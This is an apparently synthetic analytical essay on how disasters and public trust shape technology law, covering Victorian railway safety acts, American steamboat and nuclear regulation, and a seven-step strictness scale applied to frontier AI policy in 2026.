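# How lost public trust changes the law on new technologies, and what that predicts for AI

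## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Most new technologies reach the market before anyone has written a law for them. Until a legislature acts, they are covered by general law, such as contract law, property law and the rule that someone who carelessly injures another person must pay. Sometimes a legislature shields a new industry from part of that law. Some new industries later come under strict rules, occasionally within months of a disaster. Railways, nuclear power, medicines and social media have each gone through part of this sequence, with different results. The companies that build the most capable AI models are now somewhere near the start of it. By early December 2026, they had made voluntary promises to the White House, two American states had enacted disclosure laws, and members of Congress had proposed bills that would let officials stop a model's release.

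The question is whether lenient law gives way abruptly once the public has seen serious harm or stopped trusting the industry, or tightens step by step, with disasters mattering less than they seem to in hindsight. The answer affects how to forecast AI law. If change is abrupt, a year of little action in Congress is poor evidence about the next one, whereas the modest laws already in force are the best guide to what follows if change is gradual.

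### Three rival answers

The conventional answer is that crises lead to new laws. *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) starts from this common observation and cites a long line of research on how disasters, scandals and other shocks spur regulation. Political scientists have a more general version called punctuated equilibrium, the finding that policy mostly stays the same and occasionally changes a great deal at once. If the conventional answer is right, the law governing an industry should change little for long periods, and each large change should come soon after a focusing event, meaning a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn of at the same time.

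The opposing view is that law accumulates. Marc Eisner, in a book on regulatory change since the 1970s, accepts that the Great Depression and Earth Day in 1970 mattered, but argues that change often takes more gradual and less visible forms, such as layering, conversion and drift. In layering, legislators add new rules on top of old ones. In conversion, officials turn an existing institution or power to a new purpose. In drift, a rule stays the same while the world around it changes, so its effect changes too. On this account, most tightening comes through amendments, agency decisions and court rulings, and the dates of disasters should not stand out on the timeline. *Comparing Regulatory Systems* (Ogus 2002) describes a similar pattern in countries with an English-style common law, where lawyers long regarded state intervention as exceptional and regulatory techniques emerged piecemeal,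 with little attempt at coherence across sectors. This piecemeal growth is only limited support for the gradual view, because a disaster could have prompted each piece.

The remaining possibility is that harm and law have no reliable link. Burns, Clifton and Quaglia (2017), in *Explaining policy change in the EU*, compared financial regulation and privatisation policy in the European Union after the crisis that began in 2008. Policy changed little in one area, although European leaders demanded a new model, and significantly in the other, although the law limited what governments could do. Fernández-i-Marín, Hurka and colleagues (2019), in *Systemic Dynamics of Policy Change*, studied how economic crises affect social, environmental and morality policy. They found that in areas remote from the crisis, policy becomes more incremental and large jumps become less likely, but the jumps that do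 occur tend to be extreme. A shock can apparently hold back change in one field while it drives change in another.

These answers can be combined. Saunders and Patel (2021), writing on the Bank of England staff blog, compare financial rules to the sciences as described by the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, in which long calm periods separate revolutions. They argue that a crisis often prompts a sweeping reform, after which the rules change little for some time. Their example is banking, where the major reforms that followed the crisis of 2007–08 were ending and they expected later changes to be more incremental. Abrupt change does sometimes happen, but it is disputed how much of all tightening comes soon after a shock and how many shocks bring none. Shocks that bring none are easy to forget, and anyone who starts from a strict law and looks back for a disaster will usually find one, because industries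 have many accidents. A fair test starts from the accidents, including those followed by no legislation, and counts how many were followed by stricter law.

### What makes law permissive

A permissive regime is law that lets an industry operate without prior approval and limits what it pays for harm. Four legal tools do most of the work:

- Immunity removes liability for a whole class of harm. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act has protected websites since 1996 from most lawsuits over what their users post.
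- A liability cap leaves the company responsible, up to a ceiling. Congress set one for nuclear accidents in the Price–Anderson Act of 1957.
- A negligence rule makes a company pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. In 1860 an English court held that the Taff Vale Railway owed nothing for a wood that sparks from its engine had burned down, because the railway had not been careless.
- A voluntary code is a promise with no legal penalty for breaking it. The accord that AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026 is one. At its launch the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

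Negligence law counts as permissive here because it makes companies pay only for harm they cause carelessly, whereas under strict liability they pay however careful they were. Permissive law also determines who bears the early costs of a technology. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* points out that the cost of preventive rules falls first on developers, who usually pass it on to customers. When the law responds only after harm has occurred, the cost falls first on the victims, who must then seek compensation through proceedings that may be slow, expensive and uncertain.

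Few industries fit the definition exactly. American nuclear plants needed a federal licence from the beginning, but Congress also capped what their operators would pay after an accident. Mixed cases like this are one reason to grade the law on a scale.

### The strictness scale

"Lenient" and "strict" are too coarse for comparing a Victorian railway act with a bill on AI. Policy on genetically modified crops is also not a simple thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to the foreword to Paarlberg's *The Politics of Precaution*, and the countries that held back used anything from partial restrictions to outright bans. A seven-step scale, from 0 to 6, allows a finer comparison.

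| Step | Kind of rule | Plain example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | General law or immunity | A management consultancy answers only to ordinary contract and negligence law |
| 1 | Voluntary commitments | Members of a trade association sign a code of conduct |
| 2 | Compulsory disclosure | A food company must print the ingredients on the packet |
| 3 | Duties enforced after harm | An employer must keep a factory reasonably safe, and faces prosecution after an accident if it did not |
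| 4 | Compulsory outside testing | A listed company must have an independent firm audit its accounts |
| 5 | Official power to block release | A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it |
| 6 | Moratorium | New York State bans fracking for oil and gas |

The steps are in order of how much discretion the company loses, above all its freedom to decide when a product is ready. A company that signs a code can still abandon it. Under a disclosure rule, it still makes every decision but can't keep those decisions secret. A duty enforced after harm lets a court or an agency review the decision later, while compulsory testing involves an outsider even if nothing has gone wrong. At step 5, an official makes the final decision. A moratorium rules out case-by-case decisions altogether. Ogus's textbook *Regulation* covers the main forms in much the same order, with chapters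 on information rules, then standards, then prior approval.

Steps 0 and 3 can be hard to tell apart because both act after harm. But the ordinary negligence law of step 0 applies to everybody, while step 3 begins when lawmakers write a duty for a particular industry or activity. Preventing harm and responding to it also overlap. The Institute for Law & AI classes licensing and testing before release as preventive and incident reporting as responsive, but it lists liability as both, because the threat of a lawsuit changes what companies do beforehand.

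A higher step does not always cost a company more or make the public safer. One large damages award at step 3 can cost more than years of routine tests at step 4. A rule's effect also depends on enforcement. The Institute notes that a company may treat a small fine as a cost of doing business, and that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity. The scale only ranks the steps, so a move from 1 to 2 need not be as large as a move from 4 to 5. A statute with provisions at several steps is rated at its highest binding step.

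### Trust in companies, trust in government, and fear

Writers on technology policy often use "public trust" for three separate attitudes. The first is trust in the industry, the belief that companies will act safely and honestly. The second is trust in government, the belief that officials will oversee those companies competently and fairly. The third is fear of the technology, the expectation that it will do harm whoever runs it. A person can easily hold one of these attitudes without the others. A nervous flyer may think highly of both airlines and aviation regulators, and someone who believes that bankers are dishonest is not usually afraid of bank accounts. The three attitudes may also affect the law differently, since a voter who distrusts both companies and officials has no obvious reason to give the officials more power.

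Pollsters measure trust in an industry by asking how much confidence people have in its companies or in their leaders. The best-known American question about trust in government is how much of the time people can trust the government in Washington to do what is right. The forerunner of the American National Election Studies first asked it in 1958. Narrower questions cover confidence in one agency, or in the government's ability to regulate one technology. Questions about worry and about whether a technology will do more harm than good come closest to measuring fear.

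Answers to these questions are often reported together, as if they measured the same thing. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 74 percent of Americans said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. That measures trust in the industry or, strictly, in its executives. More than half thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, which is closer to fear. In the same poll, 91 percent wanted the country to set safety guardrails for AI. This is a policy preference, and it does not show whether the same people trust Washington to set them or would change their vote over the issue.

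A collapse in trust is a large, fast and lasting fall in the share of people who believe that an industry or its overseers will act safely and honestly. The 74 percent figure comes from a single point in time, so it cannot show a fall. To measure one, pollsters have to ask the same question in the same words before and after. A young industry may also never have had much trust to lose.

### Frontier AI and what would count as tightening

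Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the term a moving relative benchmark, so a model drops out of the category as better ones arrive. It puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also build frontier models, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

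A legal definition needs a firmer boundary. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency sets that boundary using a classified benchmark of cyber abilities. The order's "covered frontier model" is therefore a narrower category than frontier AI, and could exclude a model that leads the world in biology.

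Tightening is a binding legal change that moves an industry up at least one step of the scale. Much of the AI oversight in 2026 does not meet that definition. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. These pledges belong at step 1 rather than step 4 because they are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline to finish. The framework in the June order also belongs at step 1. Under it, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and section 3(c) of the order rules out reading the framework as authority for a compulsory licence. Bills do not count until they become law. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven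 AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, one of them with an outside-audit requirement, and that none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, count as step 2 because they require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, with civil penalties for those that don't. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which imposes a duty of "reasonable care", is an example of step 3, but it targets discrimination by automated decision systems, and the state delayed its start until at least June 2026.

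Congress has proposals for nearly every step above that. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three, all of which would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models (step 5):

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model.
- The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.
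- The revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations and has no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Bernie Sanders has gone further and called for a pause on advanced AI, which would be step 6.

A national law can also loosen regulation. A Senate draft described by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, would create a duty of care and a power to block models, but would also override state laws on the same subject (preemption). If negotiators dropped the first two provisions and kept preemption, the industry could end up lower on the scale than before.

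The hardest case to classify is the Commerce Department's decision on 12 June 2026 to apply export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) described a federal ban on foreigners using Fable 5. According to the Center for American Progress, the public lost access altogether in practice. Two weeks later OpenAI held back the open launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress concludes that the voluntary framework is effectively a licensing system, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same view in June. A Just Security commentary on the June order argues that the administration could not lawfully have created compulsory licensing without an existing statutory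 power or a new act of Congress, and that the courts would quickly block an attempt.

Both arguments can be right. OpenAI had planned an open launch and gave a limited one, so it lost the kind of discretion that the scale measures. But an order against one company's models and a request to another are not a rule for the industry, and a later administration could drop the practice without repealing anything. Frontier AI was at step 5 in practice while federal law stayed at step 1. The episode becomes a tightening only if a binding rule also covers the next company.

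## Why law starts out lenient: railways from charters to compulsory safety rules

Building a public railway in Britain required an Act of Parliament, which created the company and let it force landowners to sell. American states granted much the same powers by charter. Legislators could therefore set safety conditions before a line opened, but they mostly used the Acts and charters to get lines built.

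### Charters and the power to take land

Promoters promised that a railway would enrich a whole district, and legislators wrote that promise into the law on land. If a company and an owner could not agree on a price, a jury set one. In many American states the jury could deduct any value the line would add to the owner's remaining land, so a farmer might lose a strip of field for little or no cash.

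Landowners and canal companies could see in advance that they would lose from railways, and they hired lawyers. They defeated the Liverpool and Manchester Railway's first bill in 1825. The next year the promoters returned with a new route and a large new shareholder, the Marquess of Stafford, who profited from a competing canal. Parliament passed that bill. Early railway Acts did contain rules on fences, bridges and maximum tolls, which were roughly what landowners and traders had asked for. The passengers and railway workers who would die in collisions ten years later could not organise, because they did not know they would be the victims.

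A committee of MPs could not have written good safety rules in 1826, because hardly anyone had run a steam railway for passengers. The engineers who knew most worked for the railway companies. When the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for commerce, needed railway inspectors in 1840, it chose army officers from the Royal Engineers, who had no stake in the companies but little experience of trains.

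Competition between states for trade made American legislatures especially generous. New York opened the Erie Canal in 1825 and drew western trade away from other ports. Maryland responded in 1827 by chartering the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad, with the power to take land and an exemption from tax. A state that attached costly conditions risked losing the line and its trade to a neighbour. Generous terms were also hard to withdraw, because the Supreme Court had held in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819) that a charter was a contract, which a state could not rewrite on its own. According to Scribner's *Slow Train Coming* (2013), a paper from a free-market think tank, the industry then went largely unregulated for two decades. New Hampshire set up the first state railroad commission in 1844.

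At the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester line in September 1830, a locomotive ran over and killed William Huskisson, an MP and former president of the Board of Trade. Policymakers could hardly have missed the accident, but Parliament passed no general railway safety law for another ten years.

### Did American judges subsidise industry?

The legal historian Morton Horwitz argued in 1977 that American judges also favoured new industries, through the law on compensation for injuries (tort law). In his account, courts applied strict liability before industrialisation, but nineteenth-century judges retreated to a weak version of negligence so that young industries would escape much of the cost of the harm they did, leaving injured people to bear it. *The Torts History Scholarship of Gary Schwartz* (Rabin, 2002) sets out this argument, which Lawrence Friedman and Charles Gregory made in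 other forms.

The fellow-servant rule is the best evidence that the law was lenient toward early railways. In *Farwell v. Boston and Worcester Railroad* (1842), an engine driver lost a hand because another employee had left a switch in the wrong position. The Massachusetts court held that the railroad owed him nothing because a fellow employee had caused the injury, and it reasoned that his wages already included payment for the danger. Workers also lost their cases if they had been careless themselves, or if a court found that they had accepted the risk by taking the job.

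Gary Schwartz, a law professor, tested the subsidy argument by reading every tort opinion that the supreme courts of New Hampshire and California issued in the nineteenth century, and later those from South Carolina, Maryland and Delaware up to 1860. He found little sign that strict liability had ever been the rule, so the courts had little strict liability to abandon. He also found that judges applied negligence firmly against industry. They were reluctant to reject a claim because the victim had also been careless, and they held railroads to an especially high standard towards passengers. Peter Karsten reached a similar view in a 1997 book, according to the notes in an Open Casebook chapter on Horwitz's critics.

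Schwartz admitted that injured workers did not fit his account. He later suggested that judges pitied sailors and identified with passengers, but had neither feeling for railroad workers. Rabin finds this strained, since the same judges would presumably have treated a railroad worker like anyone else if a train had hit him in the street. He thinks judges saw workplace injuries as a matter of contract, with the risk as part of the bargain. He also criticizes the reliance on appeal court opinions, which cover only the claims that somebody thought worth bringing. Whole classes of victim had no claim. Someone hurt by a badly made tool, for example, could normally sue the manufacturer only if they had bought the tool directly from it.

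The idea that judges set out to subsidise industry has therefore not held up well, at least in the states Schwartz studied. But both sides accept that the law left industrial workers to bear most of the cost of their accidents. *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) cites a summary of several studies in which the families of workers killed on the job received eight months' pay on average, and about 40 percent received nothing. Whatever the judges intended, payments that small gave employers little financial reason to spend heavily on safety.

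### Britain: inspectors who could only advise

Parliament's first general safety law, the Railway Regulation Act of 1840, made companies report accidents that injured people and give notice before opening a line. It let the Board of Trade send inspectors, who could report that a new line was dangerous but could not stop it from opening. vLex's *Railway Regulation Act 1840* reproduces a clause that also made companies submit the by-laws they imposed on the public. The Act was at step 2 on the strictness scale, compulsory disclosure.

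On Christmas Eve 1841 a Great Western goods train ran into a landslip in Sonning Cutting, near Reading. Its third-class passengers were riding in low-sided open trucks between the engine and the heavy goods wagons. The wagons crushed them, and nine died. The inquest jury imposed a deodand of £1,000, a medieval forfeit on any object that had caused a death. By the nineteenth century juries named a sum, which went to the Crown or a local lord and not to the victim's family.

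The following summer, Parliament let the Board of Trade postpone the opening of a new line until its inspector was satisfied. This brought new lines to step 5 within two years of the first safety law, but railways that were already open stayed at step 2. The new power could not have prevented the Sonning accident, because trains had been using the cutting since 1840.

Deodands alarmed the companies because a jury could impose one without proof of carelessness, although higher courts often struck down the large ones on technicalities. Families could not sue over a death, so it could cost a railway less to kill a passenger than to injure one. In August 1846 Parliament abolished the deodand and passed a separate Act, the Fatal Accidents Act, that let close relatives claim damages if they could show fault. Families gained a great deal, but the change did not move railways up the scale, because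 the companies had exchanged an unpredictable penalty for ordinary negligence law.

For the next four decades the inspectors investigated accidents and recommended three main precautions:

- The block system allows only one train at a time into each section of track. Many lines instead relied on leaving a few minutes between trains.
- Interlocking connects the signals and points mechanically, so that a signalman cannot signal a train onto a route that conflicts with another.
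- A continuous automatic brake works on every carriage and applies itself if the train breaks apart.

The companies could ignore all of this advice. Francis Channing, a Liberal MP, described the results in an 1886 speech to Parliament, printed in Hansard. Acts of 1871, 1873 and 1878 had made companies publish returns on accidents, signalling and brakes, but some companies reported using the block system when their staff routinely evaded it. A Royal Commission had recommended powers to compel the companies in 1877, and a government bill had included them in 1884, but it did not become law. Later in 1884, 24 people died at Penistone after a brake failed, and Parliament still passed no such law.

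Opponents of compulsion usually argued that companies should carry the whole responsibility for safety, and that the cost of compensation would keep them careful. Channing replied that this cost was tiny. By his figures, compensation for injuries came to between a sixth of a penny and a halfpenny per train mile, around 1 percent of the two and a half to three shillings it cost to run a train that far. When prosecutors did hold someone responsible, it was usually a tired signalman or driver, and never a director. Compulsion also faced a political obstacle, because more than a hundred MPs in this period were railway directors.

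The public had been frightened of trains for most of this time. In an op-ed in The Salt Lake Tribune, the literature scholar Megan Ward quotes an 1851 poem from the magazine *Punch* that put the odds of something going wrong on a train journey at ten to one. Queen Victoria complained to the railway directors in 1865 and urged the prime minister to legislate after a crash in 1872, but public fear and royal pressure led only to more paperwork.

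The Board still had some leverage. Companies regularly needed new Acts to extend their lines, and the Board sometimes held up their bills until they improved the old track as well. Channing approved of the aim but called the method "stratagem and obstruction". It was also slow. In March 1877 the Board wrote to the London and North Western Railway, urging it to change its brakes (the letter was read out in an 1879 debate recorded in Hansard). Nine years after that letter, by Channing's account, nearly half of the company's carriages still had the old brakes.

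### Armagh

On 12 June 1889 a train full of Sunday school children and other day trippers left Armagh, in the north of Ireland, for the seaside. According to the Board of Trade inspector's report, *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889*, the train had fifteen vehicles, two more than the driver had expected, and stalled about 200 yards short of the top of a long hill. The staff decided to take the train over the hill in two parts and uncoupled the last ten vehicles. The train's brake was not automatic, so it stopped working on any carriage cut off from the engine. Only a handbrake and some stones under the wheels held the ten vehicles on the slope. The vehicles ran back a mile and a half and hit the next train, which had left Armagh about twenty minutes after the first.

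By 8 July, 78 passengers had died, 22 of them aged fifteen or under, and 260 had been injured. Later accounts usually give 80 deaths. The inspector concluded that an automatic brake would almost certainly have prevented the collision. If the line had used the block system, the second train would still have been standing at the platform. The line had opened in 1864, before the Board required the block system on new lines, and the company had never added it.

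Six days after the collision, Channing questioned Sir Michael Hicks Beach, the president of the Board of Trade, in an exchange recorded in Hansard. Hicks Beach accepted that inspectors had been recommending automatic brakes since 1877, in reports on many hundreds of accidents. Channing also referred to legislation the minister had already promised. Hicks Beach said only that he would consider acting that session if the inspector blamed the brakes in his report.

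It did, and he introduced a bill on 15 July. This version also covered level crossings and the couplings between goods wagons, which killed and maimed railway workers who had to step between the buffers to fasten them. On 23 July he told the Commons that opposition to the coupling clauses was large and persistent, and offered to remove them. According to Hansard, one MP said "I object", which was enough to stop the debate. A week later he introduced a shorter bill without the coupling clauses.

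Even that bill drew few MPs to its main debate on 2 August. Hansard records that someone challenged whether the forty members needed for a quorum were present. Several MPs regretted the loss of the coupling clause, and one blamed the owners of private wagons more than the railway companies. John Brunner, a Liberal, argued that passengers would be safer in the long run if Parliament left decisions about equipment to people who understood it. Nobody voted against the bill. The *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* became law on 30 August, 79 days after the collision.

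The Act let the Board of Trade order any railway to adopt the block system, interlocking and continuous automatic brakes on its passenger lines by a fixed date. If a company did not comply, the Board could ask the Railway and Canal Commission to enforce the order (Irish Statute Book). Companies could borrow to pay for the work, and the new lenders could rank ahead of existing ones, which one peer called "a very strong" power (Hansard). The Act does not exactly match any step of the strictness scale. It went further than step 3, because the Board did not have to wait for an accident, but it gave officials no power to close a line.

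The speed of the law is hard to explain without the Armagh disaster, but the disaster contributed almost nothing to its content, which inspectors had worked out long before. In June 1889, about 60 percent of the vehicles on English lines already had continuous brakes that met the Board's conditions, while 22 percent had continuous brakes that fell short and 18 percent had none. The Act forced the slower companies to catch up.

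The disaster did affect which recommendations Parliament adopted. It took up the ones that would have saved the excursion passengers and dropped the one on couplings, which would have saved workers, who died one or two at a time. Parliament did not legislate on couplings until 1900. The rapid action also ended once the bill received royal assent. Hansard shows that in August 1890 the Board had still not issued a brake order to the company whose train had crashed at Armagh, although the company had promised to fit the brakes.

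### America: prices first, deaths later

American railroads came under strict law in a different way. Midwestern farmers depended on one or two railroads to carry their grain, and they resented what they paid. Unlike accident victims, they had the same complaint every harvest, and from 1867 they had an organisation, the Grange. Between 1871 and 1874 Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin passed the Granger laws, which limited what railroads and grain warehouses could charge. The Supreme Court upheld the Illinois limit on warehouse charges in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), ruling that a state may regulate private property that is "affected with a public interest". But Wisconsin and Iowa repealed most of their Granger laws within a few years of passing them.

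In 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not set rates for journeys that crossed state lines, which left most long-distance traffic with no regulator. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act the following year. It required reasonable rates, banned secret discounts to favoured customers and created a federal commission. The Hepburn Act of 1906 let the commission set maximum rates, a power that Congress largely withdrew decades later. These laws did not depend on a disaster, and the 1887 Act was not a response to railroad deaths. Price controls also don't belong on a scale about the release of dangerous products.

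Safety regulation developed separately. By 1885, 24 states and the Dakota Territory had railroad commissions, most of them concerned with safety and financial inspection, according to Scribner. Several states had also made safer couplings compulsory by 1886, as Channing told the Commons. The new federal commission then began publishing national accident figures, which showed that about 2,000 railroad workers were killed and 20,000 injured in a year. President Benjamin Harrison compared their danger to that of a soldier in wartime. In March 1893 Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act, which required automatic couplers and power brakes on trains running between states. Companies had until 1898 to comply, later extended to 1900.

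So Congress ordered safer couplings seven years before Parliament did, without a disaster like Armagh to prompt it. This is good evidence for the gradual view of regulation described earlier. States acted first, and an agency created to deal with prices collected figures on deaths that strengthened the case for a safety law.

### Why regulation displaced lawsuits

All these laws replaced a system in which victims sued after an accident with one in which officials set rules beforehand. Courts had dealt with harm by businesses for a century. Glaeser and Shleifer, two Harvard economists, argue that the United States made the change between 1887 and 1917 because large companies had learned to defeat the courts. They hired better lawyers, delayed cases for years, influenced the choice of judges and sometimes paid bribes. During a fight over the Erie Railroad, the New York legislature in effect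 auctioned its decisions to two rival tycoons.

Their model shows why regulation might hold up better than lawsuits under this treatment. A company can take a precaution or skip it, and the threatened penalty has to be large enough to make the precaution worthwhile. Suppose the precaution costs a small firm $1,000 and cuts the chance of an accident from 10 percent to 5 percent.

Under strict liability, the firm pays after any accident, so the precaution lowers its chance of paying by only 5 percentage points, and the penalty must exceed $20,000 to make the precaution worthwhile. Under negligence, a firm that takes the precaution pays nothing, so the precaution removes the whole 10 percent risk of paying, and a penalty above $10,000 is enough. If an inspector catches half of all firms without the precaution, a fine above $2,000 is enough. In general, the penalty must exceed the cost of the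 precaution divided by the amount by which the precaution reduces the chance of paying.

Now suppose that any firm can escape a penalty by spending $30,000 on lawyers, delay or bribes. In the model, the necessary penalty rises with the size of the firm, but the cost of escape stays at $30,000.

| Size of firm | Strict liability | Negligence | Regulation | What still works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
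| Small | $20,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 | All three |
| 2 times larger | $40,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 | Negligence and regulation |
| 5 times larger | $100,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 | Regulation only |
| 20 times larger | $400,000 | $200,000 | $40,000 | Nothing |

These figures are invented, but the order in which the systems fail follows from the model. Under regulation, firms that gain nothing from the precaution must also pay for it, because the inspector cannot tell which firms they are. Regulation is therefore worthwhile only where the harm is large enough to justify that waste.

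American firms grew. An incomplete survey in 1832 found 106 manufacturers with assets above $100,000. By 1917, 278 firms had assets above $20 million. In 1888, one modestly sized Boston railroad employed three times as many people as the Massachusetts state government.

Other parts of the theory are weaker. Glaeser and Shleifer describe a country that started out under strict liability, but Schwartz did not find that rule in the early cases. They acknowledge his work and base their argument on the years after the Civil War. They also assume that regulators are harder to defeat than judges. But the first chairman of the federal railroad commission had been a lawyer for railroads, and in the economist John Kay's account, the commission ended up managing a cartel on their behalf.

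In Britain, Channing complained that compensation was too small to influence directors and that prosecutors went after the wrong people, not that judges were corrupt. A later version of the theory fits this better. Shleifer (2010), in *Efficient Regulation*, attributes regulation to the failure of courts to settle disputes "cheaply, predictably, and impartially", which covers much more than bribery.

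### Steamboats: a weak law, then a strong one

American steamboats fit the theory less well, because Congress regulated them when firms were still small and, on Glaeser and Shleifer's account, courts could still cope. But steamboat boilers sometimes exploded, and in April 1838 all four boilers of the *Moselle* blew up at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Congress passed a safety law that July. It required inspections but did not define a safe boiler, and it required owners to carry "suitable" lifeboats without specifying a number. Local federal judges appointed the inspectors. Most people who understood boilers made money from steamboats and so could not serve, which left the judges few good candidates.

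Steamboat explosions continued, and in July 1852 the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson after racing another boat. It carried about 500 passengers but only two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died. Congress passed a much stronger law 33 days later, which specified boiler materials, required pressure tests and made pilots and engineers obtain licences. Congress did not have to work out all these rules from scratch, because the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia had tested boilers with federal money in the 1830s and recommended many of the same measures. Parliament also already had expert advice when disaster came in 1889.

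Laws did not always follow disasters quickly. The worst steamboat disaster, the explosion of the *Sultana* in April 1865, killed more than 1,100 people, and by some estimates over 1,700. Congress took six years to put steamboat inspectors under a central federal service.

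## How a protected industry loses political support: nuclear power

American nuclear power had a government agency whose job was to make it succeed, which the railways did not have despite their many allies in Parliament and the state legislatures. From 1954 a federal commission both promoted the industry and licensed its plants, overseen by a single congressional committee that wanted more reactors. By 1977, two years before the accident at Three Mile Island, Congress had split the commission in two and abolished the committee, and utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors.

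### Policy images and closed venues

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones used the case of nuclear power to develop punctuated equilibrium, a term they took from evolutionary biology, into a theory of how policy changes. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for their best-known book, they wanted to explain how a powerful industry can lose.

In this theory, Congress and the president can deal seriously with only a few subjects at once, so they leave the rest to small groups of specialists, typically an agency, a congressional committee and the companies concerned. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, call such a group a policy monopoly when a single interest dominates it. The monopoly depends partly on a favourable policy image, meaning the way people generally understand and talk about the issue. It also depends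 on a closed venue, an institution with authority over the issue whose members share that image. Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, adds that insiders can describe the subject as dull or technical so that outsiders leave it alone.

While the image and the venue both hold, complaints produce small adjustments at most. The monopoly breaks down in roughly this order:

1. Critics draw attention to another side of the subject, such as the danger of reactors instead of the promise of cheap power. The facts need not have changed.
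2. The new image gives other institutions a reason to claim authority. A committee on water pollution has no say over reactor design, but it may have one over the warm water that a power station discharges.
3. Critics take their case to whichever institution seems most sympathetic, which political scientists call venue shopping.
4. Hearings and rulings in the new venues attract press coverage, which damages the image further and brings in more institutions.

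Each change makes the next one easier, a process called positive feedback. In their 1991 article on nuclear power, Baumgartner and Jones called the result "subsystem collapse". In a passage reproduced on the web page *Subsystem collapse*, they define it as a reorganisation that lets interests unsympathetic to the industry intrude in policymaking "in critical ways", and they accept that there are degrees of collapse.

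Federal crime policy shows how quickly the loop can run. In the late 1960s, press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings about crime rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues do not claim to know whether the press, the public or Congress started the rise.

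### A regulator with an industry to build

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the government's monopoly on nuclear technology and let private companies build power stations. According to the regulator's official history, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), officials feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would build a civilian industry first, and they wanted to show that the atom had peaceful uses. These concerns mattered more than the need for electricity. The Act required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to encourage the industry and to protect the public from it, while the AEC continued to make nuclear weapons.

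The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, nine senators and nine representatives, oversaw the AEC. Unlike other joint committees, it could send bills to both chambers, so the same 18 people controlled nuclear legislation throughout Congress. They often quarrelled with the AEC in the 1950s, mostly because they thought it was moving too slowly. In 1956 two of the committee's Democrats introduced a bill to make the AEC build six pilot plants itself, which narrowly failed.

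The nuclear industry was at step 5 on the strictness scale from the beginning, because a company needed a permit to build a reactor and a licence to run it. But the AEC's power to block a plant meant less because its officials wanted plants to open. Willard Libby, one of its commissioners, worried in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The AEC would issue a building permit while safety questions remained unresolved, expecting engineers to answer them before the plant started up.

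A dispute near Detroit showed what this could lead to. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a design that produces more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts concluded that nobody knew enough to be sure the reactor could run there safely. In June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he would attend the ground-breaking on 8 August, although the commission had not yet decided on the permit. The commission refused to show the experts' report to the governor of Michigan, and on 2 August it approved the permit by three votes to one. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in October 1966, but the accident injured nobody and Congress passed no law in response.

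### The liability cap

Private insurers offered up to $60 million of coverage for each reactor, more than any other American industry could get, but utilities and manufacturers wanted far more. In 1957 a General Electric executive told the Joint Committee that the company would stop work on a plant under construction in Illinois unless Congress dealt with the insurance shortfall. A study for the AEC that year put the worst case at 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage.

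The Price–Anderson Act, passed in August 1957, added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million, or 8 percent of the property damage in the AEC's worst case. According to Walker and Wellock, Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily because he did not want to give the industry unlimited cover. The Act's main purpose was to get reactors built, but it also helped potential victims, who could count on a large fund, and Congress could vote more money later.

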